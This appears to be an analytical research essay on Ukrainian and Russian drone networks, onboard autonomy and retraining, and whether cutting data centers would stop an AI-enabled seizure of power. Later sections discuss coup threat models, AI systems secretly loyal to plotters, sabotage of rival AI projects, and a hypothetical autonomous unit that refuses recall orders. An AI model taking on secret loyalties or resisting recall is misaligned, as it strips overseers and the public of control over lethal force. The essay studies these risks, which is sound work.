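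CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, which compares Delta with a Pentagon plan to link data from all its forces, reports how much Delta was used in 2024. Users added more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. Drone crews scheduled about 106,000 missions a month in Mission Control, a program that helps them avoid jamming one another or competing for the same frequencies. Another program, UA DroneID, identifies drones as friend or foe. Without such tools, each unit would know mainly what it could see for itself, and might jam or shoot down a neighboring unit's drone.

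Delta also uses AI to search video. The head of Ukraine's Defense AI Center told The Strategist that the AI detects roughly 70 percent of enemy hardware, each item in about 2.2 seconds, but he gave no false-alarm rate. If the AI stopped, people could still watch the video, but they would overlook more and take longer. In early 2025, even with AI, people did most of the work of classifying and recording what the video showed.

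Most accounts, including one from CSIS, place Delta's servers outside Ukraine. According to TechRadar's *Better than Palantir*, Colonel Marat Utyushev and his team moved Delta's data to foreign cloud servers around the time of the 2022 invasion. Asharq Al-Awsat, citing a Le Monde investigation, says Delta runs in commercial data centers abroad. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to introduce Delta situational awareness system for military* (2023) reports that the government formally allowed hosting outside the country on February 4, 2023.

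RUSI's *Cloud Capabilities and Obstacles to Adoption for NATO*, a 2025 commentary from a British defense think tank, confirms that Delta uses a public cloud, meaning servers the military doesn't own, but treats hosting abroad only as a possibility. The other accounts are more convincing because one of them names the officer who carried out the move. None of them identifies the countries or the cloud company.

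RUSI understands that Delta needs more computing than a single region of a large cloud provider offers, which it puts at "easily over 20,000 servers". That seems high, since Asharq Al-Awsat reports roughly 250,000 users, or about 12 per server. Video would account for much of the load, while the map itself is small. If each of 600,000 monthly reports contains 1 KB of text and a 200 KB picture, a month of reports takes up about 120 GB, which fits on a laptop.

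A force could therefore keep a useful map of its own area on a local server and let people or a few small models search the video. Delta already includes a mobile app for offline use, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling*. An offline map doesn't show what other units have seen since it was last updated, so after a few days it may still show old trenches correctly but have most vehicles in the wrong place.

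Planning long-range attacks would suffer too. A Ukrainian long-range drone's route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, chosen to avoid Russian air defenses. One operator told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, with satellite images, radar data and minute-by-minute instructions. Analysts and intelligence officers prepare these plans, so a force that lost its data centers but kept these people could still make new plans. Without fresh information about air defenses, those plans would gradually become more dangerous to follow.

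### When data centers were hit

Strikes in 2026 provide some evidence of how quickly services recover. On September 23, a Russian attack damaged a Kyiv data center used by the hosting company ITLDC, which moved customers' virtual servers to other locations. *UA2.IEV*, the company's own account, reports that it restored about 70 percent of the servers on its newest storage within two days and all of those on its current system within five. Recovery depended on separately stored backups and working data centers elsewhere. Ukraine's digital minister told UA.News that many data centers in Kyiv had stopped, but state services had kept running thanks to copies abroad and underground.

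Russian state media claim much greater military effects. In Sputnik's *Russia Rains Hell on Data Centers, Crippling Ukraine’s Command Chain & Targeting* (2026), a retired Russian colonel says a strike on the network company Omega Telecom seriously disrupted Ukrainian command, but Sputnik offers no independent evidence. Omega Telecom operated 26,000 kilometers of fiber, so a strike on it could have cut some units off from Delta even if Delta's servers were abroad and undamaged.

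Ukraine has also hit three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. According to the Armenian news site Mitk (October 2026), the strikes disrupted payments, food deliveries and other services for thousands of businesses and households. Two of the centers were still offline in mid-October. Neither side seems to have shown that such strikes stopped the other's frontline drones. Because these strikes left other data centers running, they show how a force recovers from partial losses but not how it would cope without any central compute.

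### Weeks: wear and losses

A force can run out of drones faster than it can retrain its models. Analyst Samuel Bendett estimated at the CSIS event that Ukraine used about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and Russia perhaps up to 4 million. At Ukraine's rate, 10,000 drones would last less than two and a half days.

Reusable machines last longer but wear out. If 5 percent are lost or break down on each flight and nobody repairs them, half the fleet is gone after about 14 flights, or one week at two flights a day. If technicians can return half of those machines to service, the fleet takes twice as long to shrink by half. Technicians still need a supply of spare motors, propellers and batteries, even if a local server helps them track the parts.

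### How onboard models age

An onboard model becomes less accurate when the battlefield stops looking like its training images, as Ukraine found in 2022. A volunteer team had trained models on video from fixed roadside cameras to track Russian equipment. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine, their vehicles no longer moved freely along such roads, so the cameras and the models became less useful. According to CSIS, the team had to change its approach to handle drone video, in which objects appeared at new angles and in many sizes.

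An opponent can deliberately speed up this aging with decoys. Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. If an opponent places one decoy beside every real vehicle, and the detector can't tell them apart, half of the drones that would have hit a vehicle hit a decoy instead. A 70 percent success rate then drops to 35 percent, even though the drones fly as well as before.

Besides the plastic sheeting around its propane tanks, Zaporizhzhia has roughly 240 miles (390 kilometers) of anti-drone netting, according to Tom's Hardware. A net can stop a drone however it finds its target. The sheets work only against recognition. They stand at odd angles to break up a tank's outline and shadow. They may fail if a drone's model has learned to recognize something else about the site, such as the fence around the tank. Russia could also add photos of covered tanks to its training images, and the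 sheets might then make the tanks easier to find. No one seems to have published results on how well the sheets work.

Some onboard software ages more slowly. New camouflage affects a tracker less once a pilot has marked the target, and navigation maps stay accurate longer outside heavily shelled areas. A force that still had pilots and working links would therefore lose less effectiveness than one that relied on self-targeting.

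### Retraining without a data center

A force can slow this aging by retraining its models on local computers. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets, and the defense ministry's video team found that several specialized models were much more accurate than one general model. Suppose a compact detector needs 20 billion operations per image and training takes three times as many. Going through 10,000 images 100 times then takes

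3 × 20 billion × 10,000 × 100 = 6 × 10¹⁶ operations,

or about 50 minutes on a gaming GPU that manages 20 trillion operations per second. A real run might take several times longer, but it would still finish within a day.

People would need much longer to prepare the images. Labeling 10,000 of them at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours, or about a week for two people. Installing the new model by hand on 10,000 stored drones, at two minutes each, would take another 333 hours. For comparison, the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognizes drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, according to CSIS. The team then updates all its stations remotely. Without data links, someone would have to visit each one.

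A cut-off force may also have too few new images to train a new model. A one-way drone without a link sends nothing back and destroys its camera when it hits, so its owners may not learn that it attacked a decoy. Useful images come mainly from drones that return or still have a link. The force also needs separate test images, including ones of camouflaged vehicles, to check that the new model is better than the old one. Ukraine keeps such a collection. A force would have to copy its test images to its bases beforehand, because it would lose any stored only in a distant data center.

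Russia's Mushtra-E is a commercial attempt to do this work in the field. Kronshtadt developed it with a state research institute and says it automates the whole cycle, from collecting and checking images to retraining a model and loading it back onto drones. According to Bondar, it comes in versions for permanent airbases, field units and air force headquarters, which users can link into one network. It accepts only images from the user's own drones, which protects secrets but limits an isolated unit to retraining on what its own drones have recorded.

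The design is plausible because small models need little computing power. Its performance is much less certain, since the description comes from the manufacturer, whose swarm plans have produced nothing seen in combat. Bondar doesn't report any test of how much accuracy Mushtra-E restores, and doesn't say how many people it needs to check its training images.

### An example with invented numbers

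Suppose a cut-off force has 10,000 attack drones and launches 1,000 a week. In the first week, 70 percent succeed, and the rate halves every eight weeks as the opponent adapts. All these numbers are invented. The number of hits in week k is

700 × 2^(−(k − 1)/8).

This gives 700 hits in the first week and about 320 in the tenth. The ten-week total is about 4,900, compared with 7,000 if the models did not age. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

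| Assumption changed | Hits in ten weeks |
|---|---|
| None | 4,900 |
| Success rate never falls | 7,000 |
| Rate halves every 16 weeks | 5,800 |
| Rate halves every 4 weeks | 3,600 |
| Retraining restores 70% every 4 weeks | 6,300 |
| All drones launched in the first 5 weeks | 5,900 |
| Rate starts at 35% | 2,400 |
| Only 500 launches a week | 2,400, with 5,000 drones left |

The starting success rate matters most over ten weeks. Halving it halves the total number of hits, and the hit rates reported from Ukraine vary widely. At 15 percent, the upper end for ordinary FPV missions, the force would score only 1,500 hits even if its models never became outdated. The total also rises in proportion to the number of launches until the stock runs out. Those launches depend on people to charge and load the drones and find places to send them.

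Aging matters more in a longer campaign. If the hit rate kept halving every eight weeks, a force that used 1,000 drones a week indefinitely would score no more than about 8,400 hits in total. Retraining every four weeks recovers about two-thirds of the hits lost to aging in the ten-week example, so a few technicians with a local server could be worth more than another 1,000 drones.

The example probably overstates how well self-targeting drones would perform at the start. Its 70 percent success rate is close to what CSIS reported for guided drones, but pilots had confirmed most of those drones' targets. Success rates for drones with that kind of help shouldn't fall as quickly as the example assumes. Rates for self-targeting drones would fall faster and might start well below 70 percent. The eight-week figure is also a guess, because no one seems to have measured how quickly success rates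 fall in combat when a force stops updating its models.

### Months: production and new designs

Building simple drones doesn't require a data center. The first Molniyas came from garage workshops, and volunteers with stored designs and enough parts could build drones the same way. The parts are harder to replace. Ukraine made or assembled 96.2 percent of the drones it used in 2024, according to CSIS, but many components came from abroad. A force that couldn't import chips, motors and batteries would stop building drones when its stocks ran out, even if its data centers still worked.

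Old designs would also become less useful. Bendett said at the CSIS event that developing and testing a product used to take years but now took weeks, or at most several months. Ukraine approved 140 new drone designs and configurations in the first nine months of 2024. Fitting a recognition module to a new drone can take several weeks to a month, mostly because engineers have to adjust it by hand. A force without central compute could still do this work if it kept its engineers, but it would have less data to learn from and couldn't train a new large model.

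Rebuilding the data centers could take longer than rebuilding the drones. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher quoted by Mitk, expects Russia to have trouble replacing the equipment lost in the Yandex strikes. Russia has to import most of this equipment, and sanctions and high worldwide demand make that difficult.

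## Does onboard autonomy defeat the argument that cutting data centers would stop an AI-backed seizure of power?

Onboard autonomy defeats the claim that an AI-directed force would stop as soon as its data centers did, but not the weaker claim that the people behind the force would struggle to keep governing. Governing includes tasks such as collecting taxes and working out who organized a labor strike, which a drone can't do even if it can still hit a truck.

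The full argument has three premises:

1. A small group replaces soldiers and officials with AI.
2. That AI runs in a few large buildings that use a lot of electricity.
3. Whoever disables the buildings disables the group's force.

If all three are true, the group loses its force, and probably its hold on power, when the buildings stop working.

### Who makes the argument

No one seems to have published the full argument that cutting data centers would stop a small group of people from seizing power with AI. The closest is an online post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, which argues that an AI trying to kill everyone would need a constant supply of electricity and would depend on a few data centers that airstrikes, sabotage, shutdown codes or power cuts could disable. Disabling them would work better against a rogue AI than against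 human plotters, because destroying the only computers that can run the AI would end its plot, whereas human leaders would survive and could still give orders.

Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI, argues for the first premise in detail in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought argues that AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them.

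The idea of disabling data centers comes from a separate debate about rival countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends this form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains.

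Much of the criticism concerns whether this deterrence would work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points out that the proposal assumes countries can monitor AI progress and interrupt it before anyone builds smarter-than-human systems. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals may not be able to observe each other's projects well enough. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* also rejects the proposal.

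Both sides of that debate discuss how to stop an AI before it is finished. Onboard autonomy does little to weaken the case for sabotage, because a drone's computer can't train a superintelligence. But the case for sabotage also does little to support the third premise, because stopping a training run doesn't switch off the models that a group has already copied onto its machines.

### Can a small group do without soldiers and officials?

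Forethought assumes AI far more capable than today's, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. No robot in use is close to doing that. Even the armed robots that have held positions needed operators and regular servicing. The first premise is about a possible future, but most of the evidence on onboard autonomy comes from present-day drones.

The group wouldn't have to automate a whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Tom Davidson, one of the report's three authors, says in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025) that 10 percent of the military's AI systems could be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

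*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists foreign enemies, people at the companies that build automated militaries, and leaders already in office as possible sources of such a group. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an AI-enabled coup wouldn't need the many human conspirators that a traditional one does.

Automation could also reduce the number of people a ruler needs without eliminating them. Duck of Minerva's *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), a post on a political science blog, describes hypothetical riot-control robots with remote human operators. The operators could sit in a few buildings, watched by a small number of armed loyalists. Because people make the decisions, this force might keep working without central compute, but it would fail if it lost its data links. Stopping it could therefore require cutting those links or disabling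 the operators' buildings rather than data centers.

### Two kinds of AI

The AI that steers a drone and the AI that replaces officials can run on very different computers, but the argument does not account for this difference. A compact detector fits on a drone, while an AI workforce running a country would probably need data centers, mainly because it would have to do so many jobs at once.

Suppose a regime replaces 2 million officials. Forethought assumes that AI systems could work about five times as many hours as people, so the regime needs 400,000 copies running at any moment. If one server with eight data-center GPUs can run 100 copies, which is an invented figure, the regime needs

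400,000 / 100 = 4,000 servers.

At 10 kilowatts each, they draw 40 megawatts in total, as much as a data center. So the second premise is plausible for the officials, though it is false for the drones.

Better small models would weaken the argument that cutting data centers would stop an AI-backed seizure of power. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes a Stanford University and Together AI project that measures how well open models on people's own computers can answer real questions, and how much power they use. But answering separate questions on a laptop is much easier than running a ministry, which requires keeping consistent records and coordinating thousands of decisions.

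### From "no data center" to "no force"

The third premise is false for tasks that someone prepared in advance. Russia's use of V2U drones without modems is evidence that an army has already relied on onboard autonomy for such tasks in combat.

Disabling the data centers would probably make the force slower to plan, coordinate and adapt, especially if a large model had made its plans, but the force would not necessarily collapse.

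The group's opponents might lose their computing too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* considers governments that come to depend on highly advanced AI for critical operations. If the cutoff also disabled that AI, officials trying to restore the lawful government would face the same difficulty as the group. The cutoff would then favor whichever side had more people willing to work for it, which would usually put a very small group at a disadvantage.

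### Governing takes more than attacking

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that the group would lose power. Its machines might keep attacking, but to rule a country, the group also has to find out what its opponents are doing, pay people, distribute food and change plans that fail.

In the interview, Davidson gives the historical example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back after widespread dissatisfaction with how it ran the country. The soldiers had weapons, but the country couldn't function well without the cooperation of the rest of society. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could change this by replacing the people who refuse to cooperate.

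A cutoff would remove those replacements, so the sceptic's reply is strongest against the regime that Forethought fears most, in which AI has replaced nearly everyone. Its former officials may have lost their jobs months or years earlier and would have no reason to come back on the old terms. A junta that had kept its civil service would cope better with a cutoff.

The reply is weaker if it assumes that bad government soon brings a regime down. North Korea's rulers survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, which shows that a government can fail to feed its population without losing control of it. But those rulers had a large army, a party and a secret police, all made up of people, so their survival doesn't show that a few plotters with drones could do the same.

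A small group might also want only to keep rivals out of the capital until someone restored its data centers, and for that it wouldn't need to run schools or collect taxes. The sceptic's argument is therefore stronger if the data centers stay down for a year than if they are restored within a week.

### Local servers, human staff and fear

People who doubt that a cutoff would end the group's rule can point to the local servers, human staff and fear of the machines that would remain.

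Local servers work well for narrow technical tasks, such as retraining small models, but poorly for government, at least on the scale Forethought describes. Under the assumptions above, one server does the work of 500 officials, which could keep a district office running but not replace a country's 2 million officials. Servers that can't communicate may also give conflicting orders, because each has different information.

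Human staff can solve more problems than servers can. They can repair machines, question witnesses, negotiate with a mayor and notice when an order makes no sense. But relying on them undermines the first premise, because the danger in Forethought's scenario comes from a ruler who no longer needs people and so doesn't have to fear their refusal. If the ruler needs hundreds of technicians, guards and clerks after the cutoff, each of them can bargain, stall or leave.

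The ruler might threaten the staff with the machines they maintain. That could work for a while, especially if the technicians can't tell whether their colleagues would support them. But frightened people often work slowly and hide mistakes, and killing a skilled technician leaves more machines without repairs. The ruler also needs someone to carry out the threat, and if another unit's drone is used, its crew has to cooperate too.

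Fear could be the group's most important remaining asset. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, to explain why even a minority of an army can carry out a coup. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and end up on the winning side, so they support whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement becomes more believable, and more soldiers go along with it.

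The same logic applies to a population facing armed machines. Suppose the machines in a city can attack at most 500 people in a day. If N people go out to protest, and N is more than 500, the risk to each of them is at most

500 / N.

If 500 protesters would be killed whatever the turnout, each person's risk of death is one in two in a crowd of 1,000 and one in 200 in a crowd of 100,000, so people have less reason to stay home when the crowd is larger. They therefore want to know how many others will come, and a regime can survive by making them expect few.

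A cutoff could change those expectations. If the public knew that the regime depended on its data centers, losing them would make it look weak. Officers who had been waiting to see who would win might change sides even while most of the machines still worked. But if drones attacked a crowd the next morning, people might conclude that nothing had changed. The political effect of a cutoff could therefore be larger or smaller than its technical effect, depending on what people saw in the first few days.

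Fear also makes people obey only if obeying keeps them safe. Let d be the chance that a person who defies an order gets attacked, and c the chance for someone who obeys. If H is the harm an attack would do and K the cost of obeying, a person who weighs only these things obeys when

(d − c) × H > K.

Indiscriminate attacks can be a poor way to rule, as an invented example shows. If guards with a working link attack half of those who break a curfew and 1 percent of those who keep it, breaking the curfew raises a person's risk of attack by 49 percentage points. Isolated machines that often confuse the two groups might attack 30 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second, a difference of only 10 points. They could kill more people in total while giving everyone less reason to obey.

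### Orders that nobody can cancel

A leader who loses central compute may still be able to call machines back if radio or cable links work. If those links are lost too, the machines may keep carrying out their last orders, and the leader can't redirect them, stop them or find out what they did.

The inability to recall drones matters most if the leader wants a deal. Suppose the leader agrees to a ceasefire at noon in exchange for safe passage out of the country. Any drone that took off at 11:45 without a link may still attack, and the other side can't tell whether the attack was deliberate. The leader's promises lose value because the leader can't guarantee them. The problem lasts minutes or hours for small battery-powered drones already in the air, but it could last much longer for machines that wait on the ground.

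Such a machine would be more like a landmine than a soldier. A minefield keeps people out of an area without governing anyone, and the army that laid it has to stay out too.

The machines' designers have to decide in advance what the machines will do when the link fails. If the machines stop, the third premise is true for any force whose links run through the disabled buildings. If they continue, the force survives but its leader loses control of it. Both choices have a serious drawback, so onboard autonomy isn't simply an advantage for the group.

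The Soviet Union faced a similar choice with a nuclear system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes it as a way to guarantee retaliation even if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. This was meant to deter an attack, but there would have been little chance to stop the system once it was triggered. Perimeter was also built to retaliate after a catastrophe, which is a much simpler aim than governing a country afterward.

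A working link doesn't guarantee control either. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated US missile defense system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which commanders try to recall an autonomous unit after a crisis has eased, but the unit treats the recall as conflicting with its orders to "defend at all costs" and keeps going. A flawed objective would cause this failure, but to people nearby it would look the same as a lost link.

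*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that military systems may act faster than a commander can intervene. Stop Killer Robots argues that weapons that select their own targets also weaken military control, because the operator no longer decides exactly what they attack. An army can survive an attack on the wrong building, but a small group that has just seized power may lose its few remaining allies that way.

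An isolated leader also can't check whether the machines still serve the group. A drone that doesn't return may have hit its target, crashed or never taken off, and the leader has to rely on the crew's account. In a force that needs human crews, the crews can have secret loyalties, just as Forethought worries that AI could.

### Human troops can improvise and refuse

Soldiers who lose contact with headquarters can work out what their commander would want and change the plan. The same understanding lets them decide that an order is wrong. Today's onboard models can do neither, as the table shows.

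| Situation without a link | Human troops | Machines with today's onboard models |
|---|---|---|
| The last order no longer makes sense | Can adapt it | Follow it or stop, as preset |
| The order is to attack a crowd | May obey, refuse or change sides | Attack whatever matches their instructions |
| Opponents surrender | Can take prisoners | Have little ability to recognize or hold them |
| The leader has fled | Can go home or negotiate | Continue until they finish, fail or run out of power |

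Human Rights Watch (2012) named several leaders who failed to take or keep power because their troops would not fire on their own people: the Soviet coup plotters of 1991, Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia. It warned that autonomous drones would give a dictator an army that never refused an order. In a second 2012 article, it argued that compassion, which robots would lack, can restrain soldiers from killing civilians.

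Soldiers are an unreliable safeguard, though. A post on Duck of Minerva argues that people overestimate how many war crimes come from the failings of individual soldiers and underestimate how often states order crimes and force troops to commit them. The journalist Zack Beauchamp replied that this was true of dictatorships but not modern liberal democracies. A regime that had just seized power would be closer to a dictatorship, so the post's argument would still apply. In 2012, Human Rights Watch wrote that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had to consider that his troops had a breaking point, but his army fought for another twelve years before it collapsed in late 2024.

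A cutoff makes it easier for soldiers to refuse orders, because no commander is watching and nobody can punish them at once, but autonomous machines can't refuse. In the first days, the machines might therefore be more useful to a leader who wanted a massacre, while soldiers would be more useful to one who wanted a functioning country. Either leader would depend on people again as the machines wore out.

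AI might also learn to refuse to help seize power. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and not take part in coups. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can leave room for the kind of human disobedience that helped prevent nuclear war. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one.

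The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* explains why it is hard to let military AI reject orders. Governments promise that people will stay in control of military AI, and letting it reject orders would break that promise. A machine that misunderstands its orders may also misjudge which ones to reject.

Cutting off data centers could make a seizure of power easier. Recognizing an illegal order takes knowledge of the law and of recent events, which a large model might have but a small detector doesn't. If a large model in a data center had to approve each attack, losing it would stop the attacks only if the machines were programmed to hold fire when they got no reply. If they were programmed to attack anyway, the cutoff would remove the only part of the system that might have blocked an illegal order.
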